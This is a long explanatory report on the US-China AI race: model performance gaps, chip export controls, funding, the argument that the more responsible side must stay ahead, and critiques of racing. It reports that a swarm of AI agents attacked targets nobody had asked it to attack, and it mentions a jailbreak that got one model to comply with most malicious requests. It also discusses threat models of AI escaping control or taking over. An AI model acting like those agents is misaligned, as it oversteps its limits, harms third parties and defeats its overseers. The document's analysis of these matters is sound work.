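# Why the AI race between rival countries persists, and when costs could move frontier AI into government-funded projects

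## Who is racing, and how frontier AI is paid for today

The AI race is the competition between companies and governments, especially those of the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and put it to use. The race centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. It can also find weaknesses in other people's computer systems, which is one reason armies and intelligence services are interested. Private companies build these models in both countries, but officials describe the contest as a national one. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said that his country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" (Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, 2026, opening minutes).

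### The developers and the gap between them

The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. In China they are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (GLM), and ByteDance (Doubao), with Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi close behind. Most of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the models. The American leaders mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to their models. Other countries have developers too, but JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls this fundamentally a two-country race, which is a fair description given the rankings.

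Recent estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models mostly range from about two to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a statistical method from exam marking, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, to place 35 models on one scale based on 16 sets of questions. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model appeared only about two months behind.

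The individual scores help explain the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so private tests probably deserve more weight. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing countries, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

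Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, similarly finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

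The gap looks much smaller in percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited similar figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's best score on a test called LiveBench was 81.1, about 3% below Anthropic's 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. A small difference in scores can also represent many months of work, particularly on tests where every good model already answers most of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a different mix of tests, gave the best American model 65 points that autumn and the best Chinese one 47, as Tom's Hardware reported.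 The evidence best supports a lag of six to eight months, which is close to the "six- to nine-month" lead that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

### Chips and export controls

Training a frontier model and running it for users both take very large numbers of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, is well behind. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, by Tom's Hardware's figures, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion when running a finished model. The shortage also shows in the amount of computation used to train models.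 In Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 30 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two months later.

A shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back in AI, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as an advantage, but power is of little use without chips. Chinese developers got around the shortage partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, until the US Commerce Department tightened its rules in 2026. Zhipu then reportedly delayed a release. Many people in the industry also believe that Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of the laboratories deny it.

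The effectiveness of the controls is disputed. Kyle Chan, a technology researcher at Brookings, told the podcast that they slow Chinese laboratories now but also push Beijing to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on America. Graylin is more critical, writing in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was steadily tightening the controls. His figure of two or three months is hard to reconcile with CAISI's or Epoch's. If theirs are right, the controls may have helped keep Chinese developers behind, but they have not forced them out of the race.

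### How a private company becomes a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government treats as central to the country's position in an industry, whether or not the state owns or funds it. DeepSeek shows how a company can become one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90% of the company until June 2026, when it took outside money for the first time. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reported that Liang put in about $3 billion and a government-backed AI fund about $150 million, or 2% of the total. The other outside investors had to accept a five-year lock-in and had no votes. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). DeepSeek had also helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make products that run large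 models better, which served Beijing's aim of self-sufficiency.

Owning shares is only one way a state can influence a company. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examine the Chinese state as an investor in private AI firms, a buyer of their products and their regulator. Graylin, who spent 35 years in technology businesses in China, stresses that these firms compete with each other for customers and that Beijing knew little about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. He also grants that the state can direct them when it thinks an important national interest is at stake. It has pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and it has made companies seek approval to buy Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed the sale. American companies can become national champions in a similar way, without a state shareholder. In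 June 2026, for example, the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release two of its models.

### Four costs that people confuse

Reported AI costs vary widely, often because they cover different things. Suppose a company builds a data centre, chips included, for $10 billion. This is capital expenditure, money spent on lasting assets that serve many models and customers. If everything in the building wears out in five years, a year's use costs $2 billion, excluding electricity.

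In the first year, the company's engineers spend six months and $1 billion of computing on experiments and failed training runs. The final training run, the single large computation that produces the model, then takes three months and costs $500 million. Data and salaries cost another $500 million, so developing the model costs $2 billion in total, four times the cost of the final training run. The company then opens the model to the public, and answering users keeps the whole data centre busy for the next year, at a cost of another $2 billion. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, though they may also be paying for it.

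People can therefore say that this model cost $500 million, $2 billion or $10 billion, and each figure is real. Adding the figures would be wrong, because the $10 billion already includes the computing for experiments and training. But someone had to provide the full $10 billion before there was a model to sell.

A cost figure that covers only the final training run on text also now misses most of the computing that goes into a model. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then improve it with practice on particular tasks (post-training). Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and was on course for 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, post-training's share was on course to rise from about 5% to 55%.

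### Who pays in the United States

American frontier AI runs mostly on private money. Google and Meta can use the profits of their existing businesses. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, described the spending on the Brookings podcast as a vast transfer of advertising and other revenue into data centres, with pension funds also contributing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they sell shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $65 billion in single rounds in the first half of 2026, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026). Companies also borrow by selling bonds or taking loans against data centres and chips, and lenders expect repayment whether or not the models earn anything. Edelman worried that the announced data centres will be finished only if stock market investors stay confident.

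### Who pays in China

Chinese companies have far less to spend than American ones. American venture capitalists invested $175 billion in AI in 2025 and Chinese venture capitalists $6 billion, according to figures from the investment bank CICC in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), and the big American technology companies spent six times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Foreign investors have also pulled back. Deals involving them fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

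Profits are under strain too. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell 75%, and that the company then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares. Few Chinese users pay for chatbots, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a price war could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. Lack of access to American chips also explains part of the spending gap. An analyst cited by Outlook Business observed that DeepSeek has no reason to match American computing budgets when it cannot buy those chips.

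The state makes up some of the difference. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists four sources of money: companies, the government budget, a state-dominated banking system, and stock markets together with state-backed venture funds. Public money goes largely into things that many companies can share, such as data centres, power grids and Chinese chipmaking. Some local governments give start-ups vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, the national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for further work on a network that would pool computing across the country and send jobs to data centres with spare capacity. Some in China want much more state funding. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that China's stock market investors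 are less excitable than America's, so the country must use state finance and bank credit, even if some of the money is wasted.

There seems to be no published national figure for how much of Chinese frontier AI development the state funds, and the partial figures suggest different answers. Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that Chinese capital expenditure on AI would reach $84–98 billion that year, with $56 billion from government and $24 billion from internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). That would put the government's share at 57–67%. But this was a forecast, and it covered AI facilities of every kind, including some that do little for frontier models. The new national plan tries to stop local officials from wasting money on ill-considered data centres, which suggests that some are underused.

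The visible state share of funding is much smaller inside the laboratories. DeepSeek, the best-documented case, had no outside investors before June 2026, when the state fund supplied 2% of its first outside round. The share may be rising. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions joined a second, larger round in October, though the amount they contributed is not public. One company is weak evidence for a whole country, and a list of shareholders would not show loans from state banks. Still, the Chinese state most likely pays for more than half of the country's AI infrastructure and, so far, for a small part of frontier model development.

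### The security dilemma, and two questions

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm. Similarly, a householder who buys a guard dog after a burglary may frighten the neighbors into buying a bigger one, leaving both households worse off.

The chip controls partly fit this pattern. Washington withholds chips to protect its lead, and Beijing treats that as a reason to fund its own chip industry. US officials may then see that industry as a reason to tighten the controls. This cycle can continue even if neither government wants a race. But some of the people involved openly say they fear where the AI race leads, and staying in it keeps getting more expensive. Why does neither side stop, and how expensive would frontier models have to become before private funding ran out and governments took over the cost?

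## The view that the more responsible side must stay ahead

Some of the people who most fear the AI race stay in it because they think losing would be worse. They believe somebody will soon build very powerful AI, that their own side would handle it more responsibly than the other, and that holding back would therefore make the world more dangerous. American company heads argue this openly. Chinese officials make a related argument, but in terms of fairness and openness rather than winning.

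### The American case

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the argument its best-known form in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its own chip supply, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer this offer to competing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, wrote that it was gaining support among American and allied security officials, technologists and AI safety researchers.

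The White House made a blunter case in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compared to the space race. It argued that whoever had the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This argument is mostly about national advantage, and safety is a smaller part of it than of Amodei's.

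Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes this case by describing two possible futures. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation by Chinese companies, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Communist Party uses them for surveillance and hacking, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

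Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting the first future. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could remove that limit on their power. A government could also put a new military capability into use within weeks of a model acquiring it. The paper's most interesting argument is about safety. When two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore thinks a comfortable lead would let both be more cautious, and would also make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety.

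In September 2026 Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three parts:

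- outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept whatever its competitors did;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, including some way to check that they comply.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he said democracies could slow down only by as much time as their lead over China. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), was that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend.) Amodei added that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

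Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead is probably six to eight months. To get the time he wants, the United States would have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China, and the chip controls he recommends for widening the lead are one reason Beijing is suspicious of an agreement.

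President Trump rejected even a limited slowdown. He described calls for one as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic, by contrast, warns in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects the contest to go on indefinitely. If that is right, a country could not hurry now and relax once it had won.

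### The Chinese case

Three days after the White House published its plan, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a rival one in Shanghai. The Global AI Governance Action Plan called for a central role for the United Nations, common technical standards, open-source sharing and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

Xi Jinping, China's president, returned to these themes at the same annual conference in July 2026. In the speech, which the state-run Global Times published as *Full text* (2026), he called China a "responsible major country" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He called for AI to remain under human control at all times and asked governments to keep improving their safeguards against losing that control. He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in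 AI, which reads as a criticism of American chip controls, though he named no country. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and access to an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

The organisation that Li proposed now exists, with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement the day before the speech, according to Sing Tao Headline's *世界人工智能大會︱習近平出席開幕式並發表講話* (2026).

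China's claim to be the responsible power rests mainly on sharing AI. On this view, the irresponsible country is the one that keeps the technology to itself, and Beijing answered Amodei's September essay in those terms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reported that the editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of the world losing control of AI.

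*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, sees a tension in the plan: Amodei accepts that he will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese open-source models because it competes with them. Both points are accurate, and they explain why a Chinese reader might find Amodei's offer unattractive, though they don't show that he is insincere. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power.

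Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, came closest to the American argument. In an essay that month, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"* quotes him, in Spanish, as saying that AI had become a new field of "rivalry between great powers".

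Still, the Chinese version differs from the American one. These statements claim that China must not depend on others or let others shut it out, but none claims that China must build the most powerful AI first because the United States would misuse it. Lee's description, that each side wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", fits both countries better than talk of winning does. Speeches and newspaper editorials are imperfect evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since they are written partly to persuade foreigners. The same caution applies to a company's policy papers.

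### How the belief keeps the race going

The reasoning runs in a circle, and most of it will look sensible to the people inside it:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever we do. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, described humanity as entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable".
2. The other side would handle it worse. Americans point to Chinese censorship and thin safety testing, and Chinese officials point to foreign hacking and American attempts at domination.
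3. If we hold back, we hand the lead to the worse side, so our restraint adds to the danger.
4. We therefore speed up, or try to slow the other side down by withholding chips.
5. The other side takes this as proof of bad intent. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". That confirms what it already believed about us, and it speeds up too.

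Anthropic's model Mythos Preview shows how a single event can make both sides more afraid. Mythos is very good at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected partners so that they could repair their own systems, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic considered it lucky that a Chinese company had not built such a model first, because the Communist Party could then have used it to break into American infrastructure. A Chinese security analyst quoted in the paper wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had suddenly mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Both reactions are reasonable, because a tool that finds weaknesses can help to repair them or to exploit them, and neither country can be sure which use the other intends.

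The same reasoning has also led people to start new companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei worked there until the end of 2020, by his account in The Singju Post's transcript of a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. He and several colleagues then started Anthropic to give more weight to safety. Both companies set out to make AI safer, but they also added to the competition. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete over who is safest. There is some evidence that this can happen, since Altman promised within days to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. But Amodei has concluded that such competition is not enough and that the companies must also slow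 down.

### When racing looks worthwhile

The argument can be written as a rule. A country that wants to keep the danger low will race if

q × (risk if the rival wins − risk if we win) > risk added by our own hurry

where q is how much racing raises the country's chance of winning. The left side is the danger that a country expects to avoid by racing, and the right side is the danger that it creates.

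Suppose two countries each believe that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if they win and 20% if their rival wins. Each has an even chance of winning if both race or neither does, but a country that races alone is sure to win. Racing therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 50 percentage points whatever the other does, so q is 0.5. Suppose also that each country that races adds 3 percentage points to the risk, because its engineers skip tests. Each country then expects racing to avoid 0.5 × 10 = 5 points of risk and add 3, so both race. Neither gains an advantage, and if the true risk was 15% whoever won, they have raised it to 21%. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the real risks.

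Racing can still make the world more dangerous when one country is right that it is more responsible than its rival. Suppose the risk is 10% if the first country wins and 20% if the second does. With even chances of winning, the average risk is 15% when neither races and 21% when both do. If the first country stopped alone, the second would be certain to win, and the risk would be 23%. Formal models that let each side react to the other over time sometimes give different answers, but this simple calculation is enough to explain why a well-meaning country might keep racing.

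The rule also helps to locate disagreements. With q at 0.5, racing is worthwhile in this example only if the rival's victory would be more than 6 points riskier than one's own. With a difference of 10 points, q has to be above 0.3. A country that is far ahead would probably win without hurrying, so its q is low and it can be careful. This is why Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

But the country has to get that lead first, and its rival may act before it does. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Anyone who uses the rule to argue for a large lead should therefore also weigh the risk that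 racing will provoke a conflict. Anthropic's paper, by contrast, treats an overwhelming lead as a deterrent to aggression. Both effects are possible, and nobody has measured them.

### How far the two sides really differ

Two countries can each think the other is less responsible, and one of them can still be right. The United States and China have different political systems, and their companies have different safety practices. Whether the more responsible side must stay ahead depends on how large these differences are for each kind of danger.

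American companies seem to do more to stop people from misusing their models. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can remove whatever safeguards the models have.

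Anthropic chose these figures to support a policy that would help its business. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as religious dogma and ignoring contrary evidence. But bias can't explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%. DeepSeek's model was much easier to misuse, at least when CAISI tested it.

The American record looks worse on keeping AI systems under human control, which is a separate matter from refusing harmful requests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents cast doubt on his claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, but they do not show that Chinese companies are safer. American developers run the most capable agents, so they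 have more opportunities for this kind of failure, and they have published accounts of several. A Chinese company might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. So far, the evidence does not show that either country is much better at keeping control of its systems.

It is also unclear how much an AI system's nationality would matter if humans lost control of it. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes that AI will stay under the control of whichever state owns it. An AI system that nobody could stop would be about as dangerous in California as in Hangzhou. For this danger, the difference in brackets could be close to zero unless one country is more careful than the other.

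The difference is much larger for political repression. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control the population, and better AI would make this cheaper and more thorough. Democracies could abuse AI too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei thinks they should use it only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which implies that there is some danger of abuse. But though they sometimes fail, American courts, elections and newspapers can restrain a government in ways that Chinese institutions cannot.

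Military danger differs because it depends on which country a person belongs to. Americans and Chinese citizens each have good reason to fear the other country's military dominance. Both can know all the facts and still disagree about which victory would be worse. The shared belief that drives the race therefore partly reflects a conflict of interests, which better information would not remove.

### Mirror images

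Psychologists and political scientists studied a similar pattern during the Cold War. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked to ordinary people. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that they described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union. Each side thought that the other was the aggressor, could not be trusted and had policies that verged on madness. Each also thought that the other's government exploited and deceived its people, and that those people did not really support it.

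Several of these ideas have reappeared in the argument over AI. Anthropic stresses that its quarrel is with the Communist Party, not the Chinese people. The Global Times said an essay about safety had a "hidden agenda". In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that many companies use the technique and that Washington wanted a monopoly.

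Bronfenbrenner's evidence did not come from a proper sample, and Soviet citizens may have been careful about what they told a foreigner. More importantly, he showed that the two countries' views of each other matched, which does not make both false. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship and the United States was not, even though their citizens' complaints sounded similar. A mirror image is a good reason for each side to check its beliefs, but it does not show whether those beliefs are true.

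Robert Jervis, a political scientist, worked out what such a check would involve in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He compared two explanations of hostility between states. In the spiral model, two states are in a security dilemma. Each knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other knows this too, so it mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. Reassurance can help in this case. In the deterrence model, one state really wants to expand, and concessions encourage it. The right policy for one case makes the other worse, and the two cases can look the same from outside for a long time.

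American export controls gave Beijing another reason to build up China's chip industry, but as Anthropic points out, the industry's big programmes started years earlier. The controls did not create China's ambition, so lifting them would probably not end the race.

Jervis also found that governments tend to see a rival as more united and more calculating than it is. Both sides did this in September 2026. As Stan remarks, China's commerce ministry treated a company head's personal essay as White House policy, although Trump attacked calls for a slowdown on the same day. On the American side, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but it came from a newspaper editorial. Anthropic's paper refers to a "CCP-controlled AI ecosystem", though Graylin's account of how little Beijing knew about DeepSeek before 2025 suggests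 looser control. Such mistakes make a rival look more dangerous by presenting one person's opinion as a national plan.

### The German bomb

The Allied effort to build an atomic bomb is a useful comparison, because historians know what the other side was doing. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and hinted that Germany was already interested. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had fled the Nazis. They did not want to give anyone such a weapon, but they thought Hitler must not be the only one to have it.

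They were right about Hitler but overestimated how close he was to a bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and the German programme remained small. The Allies did not know this. An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the advancing armies through Europe, and in November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

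In terms of the rule, the scientists had good reason to think that a German victory would be far more dangerous than an Allied one, but they were wrong about q. Racing did little to improve their chance of getting the bomb before Germany, because Germany was not going to build one during the war. They could not have known this in 1939, and the stakes made the decision to start defensible, but the case shows that a rival's bad character is not evidence of how close it is to succeeding.

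That mistake is harder to make with AI, because CAISI can test DeepSeek's published models and companies in both countries sell access to much of what they build. But neither side can easily see the models the other keeps private, or tell what the other's government would do with a decisive lead.

After Strasbourg, work continued at full speed at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States used the bomb on Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. American AI companies also have purposes besides staying ahead of China. If they learned that China had fallen years behind, they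 would still need to repay their investors and compete with each other.

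## The view that the race is a mistake, or not a race

Critics of the race make three different claims. Some think it is real but would be a disaster even for the winner. Others think the United States and China are not running the same race, or any race at all. Still others point out that the companies that talk most about a race with China profit from the talk. One person can hold more than one of these views, but they need different evidence and partly conflict. For example, a rival has good reason to start a war over superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, only if the first country to build it would dominate the rest. People who say AI has no finish line deny that the first country would gain such dominance.

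### A race that the winner also loses

Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at essentially all mental tasks, is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose badly if either one finishes. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. His argument rests on the premise that developers will probably build AGI before anybody knows how to control it, and that order matters more to him than the date AGI arrives.

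Tegmark has led safety research at MIT since 2017, and he gives several reasons for the premise. Companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and researchers know very little about controlling such combinations. He challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He doubts any company that claims to have a secret one, because a company that lost the race would want the winner to have the plan, and so has little reason to hide it.

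Tegmark wants countries to stop racing and build "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, such as finding medicines or preventing road deaths. Companies would have to show with numbers that their products were safe, as the builders of nuclear reactors must estimate the chance of a meltdown. Each government would adopt these standards to protect its own people, so the plan could start without a treaty. But regulators would still have to work out which systems are controllable, and a controllable system that is good at programming could also help someone build an uncontrollable one.

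*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) borrows its main premise from people who want to race, who believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The paper doesn't depend on Tegmark's premise and takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It argues that if superintelligence would give this military advantage, a country that races must get past three dangers.

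The first is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The leading country could avoid this risk only in three situations:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- The rival does not know about the project. But a project this large would be hard to hide, because it would need so much electricity and so many chips and researchers.
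- The rival expects to win. But then it must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the model has more reason to attack.

If the country avoids a war, it still has to control what it builds. A system that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Gaining such a large advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely quickly, leaving engineers little time to adapt their safety methods. A system that obeyed its owners could still end democracy at home, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign armies.

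The more decisive superintelligence would be, the worse these dangers become, so this argument is hard for a committed supporter of the race to reject. But it applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can try to keep a general lead in technology without one, and in 2024 they thought this was still the main American policy. An official who only wants better cyber defences and faster economic growth could agree with them and keep competing.

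Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rely on a different premise. They think AI could cause several separate catastrophes, and that solving alignment would directly prevent only one of them. By a catastrophe they mean something that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They list five:

- AI systems whose goals conflict with ours take power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everybody else.
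- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- AI disrupts one part of society after another until they collapse together.
- People gradually hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, until they can no longer take them back.

If each of these had a 5% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. That figure is only an illustration, and the risks may be linked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, for example, that if AI were easy to align, a takeover would be less likely but people might be better able to misuse it.

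Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer one of the better arguments for speed, that safety researchers need advanced models to study. If racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many of them work on tests for dangerous behaviour, and a test does little good if the pressure to race keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it. Laws and agreements also take time, and faster AI will not speed up lawmaking much. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain unsure what a country should do if it knew for certain that its rival would race.

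That uncertainty makes China's intentions important. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. Their case for American restraint depends on the premise that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, so the United States can still avoid provoking it into doing so.

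Rendall and his co-authors are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that the leading country's rival would attack. They argue that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely dangerous, but they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They recommend sharing safety research even without an agreement, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. For the same reason, Washington told Moscow during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

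The best reply to all four works is that control may be difficult but possible, and that a lead gives a country time to achieve it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would let the United States get that far ahead, and that Washington would then choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

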